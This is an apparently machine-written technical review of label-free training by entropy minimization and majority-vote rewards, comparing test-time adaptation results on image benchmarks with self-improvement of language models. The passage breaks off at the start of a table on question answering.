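# Label-free self-improvement of language models and the lessons of test-time adaptation in vision

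## Learning from a model's own confidence

Label-free training means further training a machine learning model on questions that come without answers. Supervised training compares each output with a known correct answer, called the label. Label-free training usually replaces the label with a measure of how confident the model is, or of how often its attempts at the same question agree. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work from 2004 on classifiers with few labels. Around 2020, vision researchers began using it to adapt image classifiers to unfamiliar images, and since 2025 others have used it to train language models on mathematics without an answer key.

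Both uses rely on confidence as a proxy for correctness. Vision researchers began studying when this proxy is reliable several years earlier, so their results should be informative about language models if the two cases are similar in the relevant way. Specifying that similarity requires some definitions and a little algebra.

### Distribution shift and test-time adaptation

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A corruption artificially degrades an input, for example by adding noise or blur, without changing its content or label. A natural shift is a change in source, style or domain that doesn't come from an image filter, such as a change from photographs to sketches.

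Most of the standard tests are based on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled training images in 1,000 classes. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes several of these tests. ImageNet-C applies fifteen corruptions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs on which a standard ResNet-50 network does no better than guessing.

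Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on unlabeled test inputs, without the original training data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines the strict version, which uses only the model's parameters and the incoming test images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats test-time adaptation as a special case of "test-time learning", which also includes self-improvement when the test data has not shifted from the training data.

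### What entropy minimization does

An image classifier outputs a probability p(c) for every class c. The entropy of that output is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

with the sum running over all classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split has entropy 0.69 and a 90/10 split 0.33. Entropy minimization is training that lowers this number and so makes the model more confident. Tent does it batch by batch, changing less than 1% of the network's parameters.

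A pseudo-label is a model's own answer, used in training as if it were the true label. Hard pseudo-labeling uses the most probable class as the target, while soft pseudo-labeling uses the full set of class probabilities. Rusak and colleagues point out that entropy minimization amounts to soft pseudo-labeling in which the targets change instantly with the model.

The case of two answers, A and B, shows what the training does. Let p be the probability of A and write p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number z, the logit, is positive when A is the more probable answer and negative when B is. Then dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z, and dp/dz = p(1 − p), which gives

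dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to z p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is positive, the step has the same sign as z, so the answer that was ahead gets further ahead. The size of z p(1 − p) is zero at an exact tie, peaks at about 0.22 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.82, and falls to 0.03 when that probability reaches 0.993. The updates therefore shrink as the model becomes certain. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) shows that updates from hard pseudo-labels shrink in the same way, and proposes a loss that avoids this. Near a tie, however, hard pseudo-labels produce their largest updates, while entropy minimization produces almost none.

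This derivation does not use the true answer. Entropy depends on the size of z and not on its sign, so a model that is confidently wrong can have entropy as low as one that is confidently right. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a refinement of entropy minimization, five times on blurred ImageNet images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies all lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

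### Sampled solutions and reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Eight attempts at one problem will usually give eight different solutions and perhaps three different final answers. The fraction of solutions that reach each answer estimates the model's probability of giving that answer, so even an open-ended question yields a probability distribution over answers, like an image classifier's distribution over classes. Self-consistency means sampling several solutions and taking the most common final answer.

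Single-sample accuracy, written pass@1 or avg@k, is the average accuracy of one sampled solution. Majority accuracy, written maj@k, is the share of problems whose most common sampled answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning, for present purposes, is a way of raising the probability of solutions that earn a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the usual objective, which maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under that objective has a simple form:

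new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

When the correct answer is known, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each sampled solution whose final answer matches the most common one, and 0 to the rest. A confidence reward is computed from the model's own token probabilities, for example as the negative of the average entropy across a solution's tokens.

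A majority-vote reward multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the most common answer by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If that factor is 2, an answer with probability 0.40 rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57, and the next round starts from there. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every step raises its probability, the process ends with all the probability on that answer. Entropy minimization and majority-vote training both move probability toward answers the model already favors, which is called sharpening. The risk is collapse, in which the label-free reward stays high while accuracy falls toward zero or chance.

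### Three claims about confidence

"Confidence tracks correctness" can mean at least three things, and papers tend to use these meanings interchangeably. For example, Niu and colleagues write in one place that entropy minimization assumes confident predictions are usually correct, and in another that it needs a reasonably calibrated model. These conditions differ, and neither guarantees that confidence tracks correctness on a particular question.

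One meaning is that confidence can rank predictions, so that across many questions the more confident ones are right more often. This is well supported in vision. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on corrupted images, and concluded that certainty can serve as supervision. The relation also holds for language models, but it is weaker. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.765 and 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the extra samples unanimously agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. On 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science benchmark, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a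 rank correlation of only 0.31 between agreement and correctness, with wide error bars.

Calibration is a stricter condition, which requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines it for sampled answers. Among questions where the most common answer has a probability of 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model is therefore wrong on 30% of those questions, and its confidence can't be used to identify which ones.

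The effect of sharpening on any single question depends on a third condition, whether the correct answer is the model's most probable one. If so, sharpening moves probability toward it. Otherwise, enough sharpening drives the correct answer's probability toward zero, however good the model's ranking or calibration is on other questions.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between how well calibrated the scores for individual solutions are and how well they separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Confidence rewards depend on scores of this kind. Suppose a model solves easy questions 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and every answer gets a score of 0.95 or 0.05 to match. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to one question. Real scores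 show some of this problem. Of the four methods compared, the best calibrated gave the correct solution the higher score in only 52.2% of pairs drawn from the same question. The best method on this measure did so in 62.3% of pairs, although its calibration error was six times as large.

### Two questions, worked through

Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly with probability 0.8. On question 2, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4 and the right answer with probability 0.3. Its confidence ranks the two questions correctly because it is higher on the one the model answers more accurately. The model's single-sample accuracy is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.55.

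Full sharpening puts all the probability on the leading answer. Accuracy goes to 1 on question 1 and to 0 on question 2, so the mean falls to 0.50, which is the model's majority accuracy. In general, full sharpening turns single-sample accuracy into the majority accuracy the model started with. It therefore helps on a set of questions exactly when the initial majority accuracy was higher than the initial single-sample accuracy.

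Partial sharpening can give quite different results. Suppose the remaining 0.3 on question 2 is spread evenly over three other wrong answers, and the remaining 0.2 on question 1 is all on a single one. We can sharpen gradually, for example, by raising every probability to a power and rescaling.

| Power | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, right answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.550 |
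| 2 | 0.941 | 0.321 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.238 | 0.617 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Mean accuracy rises by eight points, then falls below its starting value. Early on, sharpening mostly makes the scattered wrong answers less likely, which helps even on question 2. An early gain is therefore weak evidence that continued training will help. The path depends on the method, though. A majority-vote reward raises the probability of only the leading answer, so the right answer to question 2 becomes less likely from the first step.

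The same example shows the difference between two measures of label-free rewards. Label accuracy is how often the pseudo-label equals the true answer. Reward accuracy is how often the label-free reward for a solution equals the reward it would have received under the true answer. On question 2 the majority label is wrong, so label accuracy is zero. But the 30% of solutions that end in one of the scattered wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 0.3.

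If a model is calibrated, full sharpening cannot lower its average accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on individual questions. On questions where the leading answer has a probability of 0.7, the right answer has at most that probability, so single-sample accuracy is at most 70%. Full sharpening brings a calibrated model's accuracy on these questions to exactly 70%, but removes any chance of sampling the right answer on the other 30%. Sharpening lowers average accuracy only if the model is overconfident, as in the example, where the leading answers have an average probability of 0.6 but are right half the time.

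Calibration is weakest where people most want to use label-free rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke this calibration. Adaptation also worsens calibration. Rusak and colleagues found that entropy minimization on ImageNet-C reduced errors but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points.

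### Effects on other questions

So far we have treated each question separately, as if training on it changed nothing else. In a real network, all inputs share the same parameters. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing when they adapt on batches. On a single image, entropy minimization has the trivial solution of putting all the probability on the leading class, and they use batches to prevent this.

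An experiment by Press and colleagues shows how much the sharing matters. They adapted a classifier to noisy ImageNet images after removing every image it had initially classified correctly, 45% of the set. Every remaining image started with a wrong top answer, so by the argument above, training should have made the classifier worse. Instead, accuracy on held-out images rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when nothing was removed. This is probably because the noise affects all the images in much the same way, so an update that corrects for it on one image helps with the others, whatever label that image had.

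This has limits. When Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-A, where all its initial predictions are wrong, accuracy rose from 0% to only 0.13%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These photographs have no common distortion to undo. With language models, He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference on that problem, right or wrong. The condition on the leading answer therefore describes the direct effect of training on each question well, but the total effect also depends on what the questions have in common.

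### Two ways to compare vision and language

Taken literally, the comparison matches image corruptions with distorted text, such as misspellings or speech recognition errors, and natural shifts with new domains, such as medical notes for a model trained on news. If the vision results carry over in this way, label-free training should produce large gains on garbled text and small ones on unfamiliar subjects. This prediction is easy to test, but it has little bearing on mathematics problems, most of which are cleanly typed and of a kind the model has seen before.

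On a looser reading, a corruption such as noise makes a classifier less reliable at recognizing dogs in photographs but doesn't remove its ability to do so. A drawing in an unfamiliar style may instead require features the classifier never learned. The corresponding distinction for a language model is between problems it can solve but often gets wrong and problems it cannot solve.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, so any gain has to come from "hidden knowledge", which the model contains but does not readily produce. They suggest that one source of this knowledge is the difference in difficulty between computing the probability a model gives to a finished solution, which is easy, and finding the most probable solution, which can be intractable. A model may therefore rate good solutions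 highly but seldom write them. Sharpening would make it write them more often.

This looser reading is a hypothesis, and its weak point is that "ability" is unclear. The model in the example gets question 2 right three times in ten, so in an ordinary sense it can solve the problem, but full sharpening removes that ability. We also can't use the outcome of training to define which abilities a model had, because the hypothesis would then be true by definition. A fair test needs a measurement made before training, and the obvious candidate is the gap between majority accuracy and single-sample accuracy.

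## Image classifiers: large gains on corrupted images, small gains on natural shifts

Vision researchers have tested entropy minimization on many kinds of distribution shift, usually with Tent or a method derived from it. Tent changes a network in two ways, and only one involves confidence, so a comparison with language models must first distinguish them.

### How Tent works

An image classifier such as ResNet-50 processes an image in a series of layers, each of which computes many features, known as channels. Batch normalization puts each channel on a standard scale in two steps:

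x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, followed by x′ = γx̄ + β.

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the scale and shift learned in training. An unadapted network uses values of μ and σ stored from its training images. If fog lowers the contrast of every test image, the stored values no longer match the channel's actual statistics, and later layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on.

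Tent takes test images in batches, of 64 in the ImageNet experiments. For each batch it does the following:

1. It discards the stored μ and σ and computes new ones from the batch.
2. It classifies the images using the new values.
3. It takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of those predictions, changing γ and β in every normalization layer and leaving all other parameters alone.
4. It carries the new γ and β over to the next batch.

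Since classification comes before the update, each batch benefits only from updates on earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues found that updating every parameter never improved on the unadapted model, and that updating only the last layer helped at first but then did harm. Minimizing entropy without refreshing the statistics gave higher error than doing both. When they adapted on one set of images and tested on another, using equal numbers of images, the error was within 0.1 points of the error from adapting on the test images themselves, so the updates were not specific to the images that produced them.

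The two parts of Tent affect the network's features differently. Updating the statistics moved the features of noisy images toward those of clean images. Entropy minimization moved them away from the clean features and toward those of a model that Wang and colleagues had adapted using the true labels, so it does more than undo the effect of the noise.

### Results on corrupted images

Papers on test-time adaptation often use different networks, batch sizes and datasets, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested thirteen methods under the same conditions. They used the strongest level of each corruption. For each dataset, they chose settings such as the learning rate on a single task, then applied them to the other tasks.

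EATA and SAR refine Tent by skipping images with high entropy and restraining the updates. SHOT is slower and processes the whole test set before producing its final predictions. It updates most of the network, and combines entropy minimization with pseudo-labels from clustering and a term that rewards diverse predictions. CIFAR-100-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small images in 100 classes. Office-Home and DomainNet126 test natural shifts, in which a classifier trained on one style of image, such as clip art, has to classify another, such as photographs.

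| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-100-C | Office-Home | DomainNet126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 53.6 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| New statistics only | 31.7 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Tent | 43.8 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| Tent, ten epochs | 44.9 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 58.4 |
| EATA | 48.3 | 68.7 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| SAR | 45.9 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| SHOT | 45.1 | 69.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 |

Tent gains 25.6 points on ImageNet-C, 1.9 on Office-Home and 3.8 on DomainNet126. It also removes a larger fraction of the errors on ImageNet-C (31%) than on Office-Home (5%) or DomainNet126 (9%), so the larger gain does not only reflect that the unadapted classifier has far more errors to fix there. CIFAR-100-C gives a more direct comparison, because the unadapted accuracy is only a little lower than on the two natural shifts, and Tent gains 14.8 points.

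### How much of the gain comes from confidence

Recomputing the statistics uses no predictions, so its effect does not depend on confidence. It accounts for 13.5 of the 25.6 points Tent gains on ImageNet-C (53%), 70% of the gain on CIFAR-100-C, and 97% of the gain on CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class version. On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics raise accuracy from 56.5% to 79.0%, and entropy minimization adds less than a point.

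Language models have no batch statistics to correct. Their normalization layers scale each token using only that token's own features, so they store no statistics from training that could become outdated. More than half of the improvement in Tent's best-known result came from correcting batch statistics, and that part has no counterpart in language models.

Entropy minimization can also produce a large gain by itself. ViT-B/16 is an image classifier that uses the same transformer architecture as language models and, like them, has no batch statistics. When Yu and colleagues ran Tent on its normalization parameters, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 31.6% to 51.1%, and all of that gain came from lowering entropy.

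In a second case, Rusak and colleagues adapted ResNeXt-101, a large network that had learned from 3.5 billion images with noisy labels. They measured mean corruption error, which averages a network's error rates relative to those of AlexNet, an older classifier. New statistics left the error essentially unchanged (51.7% before and 51.8% after), while entropy minimization reduced it to 40.8%. When the same architecture was trained only on ImageNet, new statistics reduced the error from 66.6% to 56.8%. The 53% figure is therefore specific to ResNet-50, and confidence alone can produce large gains on corrupted images in networks that are more like language models, either in architecture or in the scale of their training.

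### Results on natural shifts

New statistics help little on natural shifts, and they make results slightly worse on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because natural shifts don't change each channel's mean and variance much. The difference between a drawing and a photograph of a bicycle is less uniform than added noise.

Tent's small average gain on Office-Home combines improvements on eight of the twelve pairs of training and test styles, no change on one and losses on three. Tent gained 6.2 points for a model trained on photographs of everyday objects and tested on clip art, and lost 2.4 for one trained on artistic images and tested on product pictures. More training did not reliably help. Ten passes over the data raised the average on Office-Home by a further 1.1 points but removed more than half of the gain on DomainNet126.

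These results show a limit of Tent and its close relatives rather than of unlabeled data, since SHOT also uses no labels and gained 9.6 points on Office-Home and 11.0 on DomainNet126. SHOT has some advantage because it can use the whole test set before it makes predictions, but giving Tent ten epochs did not close the gap. The best method also depends on the type of shift. T3A, which replaces the final layer's class weights with averages of test features, was the best of the methods that make predictions immediately on both natural shifts, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 37.7%.

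Results on other natural shifts vary widely. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), introduced another benchmark, TTAB. Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best settings for each method, which favors adaptation. On Office-Home, Tent reduced error only from 39.2% to 37.6%, in line with the table above. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Tent reduced error from 39.5% to 22.7%, and new statistics accounted for 11.9 of those 16.8 points. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, Tent raised error from 12.8% to 17.9%.

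Wang and colleagues had already reported similarly mixed results for Tent. It did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or on ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. On the VisDA-C benchmark, where a network trained on computer-rendered objects has to classify real ones, Tent cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%. For a network trained on digits in photographs of house numbers, Tent cut the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, although a method that also trained on the original labeled data reduced it to 38.7%.

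Starting accuracy seems to matter less than whether the test images share a distortion that the network can correct by rescaling its existing features. An error of 71.3% means that most pseudo-labels are wrong, but this can't fully explain the last pair, because ResNet-50 starts with 82% error on ImageNet-C and improves greatly. Corrupted images nearly always share such a distortion. Images from some natural shifts do too, but the category "natural" is too broad to identify which shifts these are.

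### Self-learning with a better loss

Rusak and colleagues offer the best evidence against a sharp divide between corruptions and natural shifts. They tuned each method on four corruptions outside the fifteen in the ImageNet-C test, then used the same settings on every dataset. Unlike TTAB, they chose settings without labels from the natural-shift datasets.

Besides entropy minimization, they tested what they call robust pseudo-labeling. If p is the probability the model gives to its pseudo-label, the usual loss is −log p. Robust pseudo-labeling replaces it with

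(1 − p^q)/q, where q is between 0 and 1.

The derivative of this loss with respect to p is −p^(q−1), which equals p^q times the derivative of −log p. The new loss therefore multiplies each image's usual update by p^q, so doubtful pseudo-labels contribute less. With q = 0.8, the factor is 0.92 for a pseudo-label with probability 0.9 and 0.38 for one with probability 0.3.

| Error (%) | Unadapted | Entropy minimization | Robust pseudo-labeling |
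|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C* | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet-C* | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet-R | 23.5 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet-A | 16.5 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

*Mean corruption error.

Robust pseudo-labeling again helps ResNet-50 more on corrupted images, cutting the error measure by 34% on corruptions and by 15% on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. For EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network trained with 300 million additional images, the reductions are 22% and 26%. The gap disappears partly because corruption harms the stronger network less to begin with. On ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, EfficientNet-L2 achieves a modest 10% reduction, while ResNet-50 gains almost nothing.

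Results from one strong network on two natural-shift datasets are limited evidence, but they suggest that the small gains on natural shifts are partly due to the classifiers people usually test. Because adapted networks were approaching their accuracy on clean images, Rusak and colleagues assembled a harder collection called ImageNet-D, which covers several distinct visual domains. They describe it as challenging even with adaptation.

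### Misleading features and uneven batches

TTAB also includes shifts other than corruptions and changes of style. In ColoredMNIST, the correlation between a digit's color and its class is reversed at test time. The unadapted network misclassifies 85.6% of test images, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two classes. Tent lowered the error rate only to about 84%, and none of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested reached 50%.

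Press and colleagues also started from wrong answers when they adapted a classifier only to noisy images it had misclassified, but the classifier's accuracy rose. The results probably differ because the errors have different sources. Noise interferes with a network that has learned the right features, so partly correcting for it makes those features usable again. The ColoredMNIST network relies on color, which is still clear at test time, and increasing the network's confidence only strengthens that reliance.

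A second group of tests changed how often each class appears. Zhao and colleagues arranged clean CIFAR-10 images so that each batch contained mostly one or a few classes. In the most extreme version, the unadapted network had an error rate of 7.8%, and Tent had 76.3%. Updating the normalization statistics alone gave 77.8%, which shows that Tent's confidence objective did not cause the failure. If nearly every image in a batch shows a ship, the batch averages describe ships, and subtracting them removes the information that identifies a ship. Language models don't normalize with batch averages, so they can neither fail this way nor gain from updating those averages.

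### Sensitivity to settings and to the starting model

Tent has few settings, but they matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, and obtained these accuracies:

| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
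| 0.001 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.01 | 66.7 | 62.3 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 19.4 |

A learning rate of 0.005 gives the highest accuracy in the table with one step per batch, but with five steps, accuracy is 40 points lower than at a rate of 0.001. Someone without labels would have no direct way to tell which of these two results they had gotten. Newer methods are still fragile in this way, as the seed-dependent results of Shamsi and colleagues show.

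Knowing the labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another test, Zhao and colleagues ran up to 50 steps on each batch, used the true labels to select the step with the highest accuracy on that batch, and carried that version of the network over to the next batch. Accuracy rose over the first several batches and then fell quickly, because the updates selected for each batch gradually made the network worse on other data. High accuracy on the current batch is therefore a poor guide to how well the updated network will do on later ones.

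The results of adaptation also depend on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues saved copies of a network at various stages of its original training and adapted each one. Copies that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterward, and SHOT made some of the weakest copies worse. Robust training and adaptation seem to fix many of the same errors. Networks trained with heavy image distortions, a standard way of making them robust, gained less from adaptation but still finished with the highest accuracy. Rusak and colleagues found the same thing with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where entropy minimization improved the standard version by 25.1 points and a robustly trained version by 11.0.

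### Two phases of entropy minimization

To understand why the same objective first helps and then does harm, Press and colleagues examined the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image just before the final classification. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates on three collections of corrupted ImageNet images and took two measurements along the way, restricted to 16 broad classes.

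Press and colleagues first measured how tightly the embeddings cluster, using the silhouette score, a standard index that compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to neighboring clusters. They also measured how far the clusters are from the training images. They matched each cluster of test images to the average embedding of one training class, choosing the matches that minimized the total distance, then averaged the distances to get what they call the shift distance.

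Accuracy rose and then fell, and the turning point depended on the data. Clustering became tighter in over 98% of cases, during both the rise and the decline. The shift distance changed little during the rise but grew during the decline, when larger increases went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Entropy minimization pulls similar images together throughout. At first the clusters stay near the training classes, so the final layer still labels them correctly. Later they drift away, and the layer's boundaries no longer match their contents.

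This account explains why Tent can learn from images it gets wrong. A misclassified image can still have an embedding close to others of its class, and pulling those embeddings together may move it to the correct side of a boundary. In a stricter version of their control experiment, Press and colleagues removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most probable answers. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 7.88 points, almost two-thirds of the gain with no images removed. The correctly classified images had much lower entropy than average (1.85 against 2.84), so removing even those alone discarded the predictions that the usual justification for Tent relies on.

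These correlations don't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy, and the measurements of clustering and drift come only from corrupted images. Entropy and clustering improve in both phases, so neither can be used to detect when accuracy begins to decline. The shift distance might work, but computing it requires the training data, which is by definition unavailable during test-time adaptation.

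Press and colleagues found a way to estimate an unadapted network's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. If a network's embeddings already form good clusters, adaptation should change few of its predictions. They therefore adapted a network for 1,000 updates and counted how many of its predictions on a fixed set of 1,000 images had changed, giving more weight to changes in initially confident predictions. They converted this count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted on a few datasets with known labels. Across 23 datasets, including artistic renditions and other natural shifts, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. The estimate alone isn't enough to decide when to stop adapting.

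### Collapse on snow and frost

The decline can be total, even on ordinary corruptions. In the ViT-B/16 experiment by Yu and colleagues, Tent's average accuracy rose from 51.1% after one epoch to 53.2% after ten. This looks like a mild improvement, but the individual corruptions show something else:

| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | Tent, one epoch | Tent, ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 15.8 | 18.7 | 0.9 |
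| Frost | 26.6 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.8 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Shot noise | 12.0 | 42.8 | 49.8 |
| Average of all fifteen | 31.6 | 51.1 | 53.2 |

On snow and frost, the classifier's accuracy ended up close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the other thirteen corruptions kept improving, by enough to raise the average across all fifteen. Starting accuracy would not have predicted the two failures, since before adaptation the network did worse on shot noise than on snow, and better on frost than on both. Accuracy after the first epoch would not have clearly shown both failures either, since it had fallen on frost but risen on snow.

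One epoch of EATA on the same network gave 67.7% accuracy on snow and 66.2% on frost, more than three times Tent's accuracy on each. The network and the unlabeled data therefore held enough information to classify most of these images, but Tent destroyed the network's ability to use it.

### Filtering, anchoring and resets

Three kinds of remedy are common, and most methods combine them. One is filtering, which skips some of the images. EATA and SAR both skip images whose predictions have high entropy, on the view that such predictions are too unreliable to learn from. EATA also skips redundant images. Yu and colleagues attribute the strong results of both methods to filtering.

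The control experiments of Press and colleagues cast some doubt on that rationale, and removing images according to their entropy gave similar results. Filtering may help mainly by keeping out updates that destabilize the network, whether or not the pseudo-labels are right. It also has the drawback of discarding data. On held-out corruptions, Rusak and colleagues reduced the error of ordinary pseudo-labeling from 53.8% to 51.9% by excluding predictions with a probability below 0.5. Robust pseudo-labeling, which gives doubtful images less weight instead of dropping them, reached 49.7% with no filter and got worse with a strict one.

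Anchoring penalizes movement away from the original parameters. EATA adds a term of the form

Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where θ_i⁰ is the original value of a parameter and F_i estimates how important it was to the original network. Important parameters can move only a little, while the others remain fairly free. This resembles the penalty for leaving the starting model in reinforcement learning, which is applied to the model's output probabilities instead of its parameters.

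Anchoring should matter most over long runs. Yu and colleagues tested this by running ResNet-50 through the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence without resetting it. Compared with resetting before each corruption, Tent's accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.1% and SAR's from 45.9% to 40.5%. EATA, which uses an anchor, fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. Entropy filtering alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because SAR uses it too. But EATA and SAR also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the anchor.

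Resets return the network to its original parameters. SAR combines a reset rule with an optimizer that favors solutions where small changes in the parameters make little difference. RDumb (Press et al., 2023) resets after every 1,000 updates. If accuracy rises and then declines, regular resets keep the network mostly in the period when accuracy is rising. But the point where accuracy starts to decline varies between datasets, so a fixed interval will sometimes be too long and sometimes discard useful progress. MEMO lowers the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of one image, which requires a lot of computation, and then resets before the next image. Resetting this often makes drift impossible but also prevents the network from learning what the images have in common.

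### Choosing settings without labels

All of these remedies add settings, such as the entropy threshold, the strength of the anchor and the interval between resets. In benchmarks, researchers often choose these settings using test labels, which nobody would have in practice. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, by Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), measures how well seven methods perform on five datasets when the settings have to be chosen without test labels. Three of the datasets (DomainNet126, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2) have natural shifts.

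The most obvious approach is to select the settings that give the lowest entropy, since that is what Tent tries to achieve. The results on CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted network scores 53.6%, were terrible:

| Accuracy (%) | Settings with lowest entropy | Settings with best true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.3 | 60.2 |
| EATA | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| SAR | 11.7 | 60.0 |
| MEMO | 61.0 | 61.3 |

The failures occur because choosing settings by lowest entropy favors collapse. A network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has the lowest possible entropy. Filtering and anchoring did not protect EATA and SAR when bad settings were chosen this way, while MEMO was safe because of its constant resets. Choosing by entropy matched or beat a middling choice of settings in only 8 of 30 combinations of method and dataset.

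Other rules worked better. Choosing the Tent settings whose predictions changed least when the image was slightly altered gave 59.6%, as did copying the settings that worked best on ImageNet-C. However, Cygert and colleagues found that no unsupervised rule was reliable across all methods and datasets, and that rules that had worked could lead to collapse when the test sequence was made ten times as long. The rankings also changed, with EATA second best when settings were chosen by true accuracy but behind Tent under four of the five rules that used no test labels. Some of the apparent progress since Tent may therefore depend on tuning that a real user could not do.

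Selecting settings with a small number of labels was much more dependable. With labels for 100 randomly chosen test images, used only for this selection, Tent reached 59.2% on CIFAR-100-C, one point below its best possible result.

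## Entropy minimization applied at test time to text and speech

If the vision results carried over directly, label-free adaptation would help language models a lot with garbled text and only a little with unfamiliar subjects. In *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both kinds of shift, as well as changes of language. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model that reads a passage and a question and marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. They trained it on English questions about Wikipedia articles, then adapted it to a stream of unlabeled test questions, keeping each update for the questions that followed.

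The noisy questions contain errors typical of keyboards, speech recognizers and translation software, synthetic in one set and real in the other. Ye and colleagues compared Tent, hard pseudo-labels and their own method, OIL, in which the adapting model learns from the answers of a second copy that stays close to the original. All three methods updated every parameter. The table gives the percentage of answers from the larger of two XLM-R models that exactly matched the reference.

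| Exact match (%) | Unadapted | Tent | Pseudo-labels | OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
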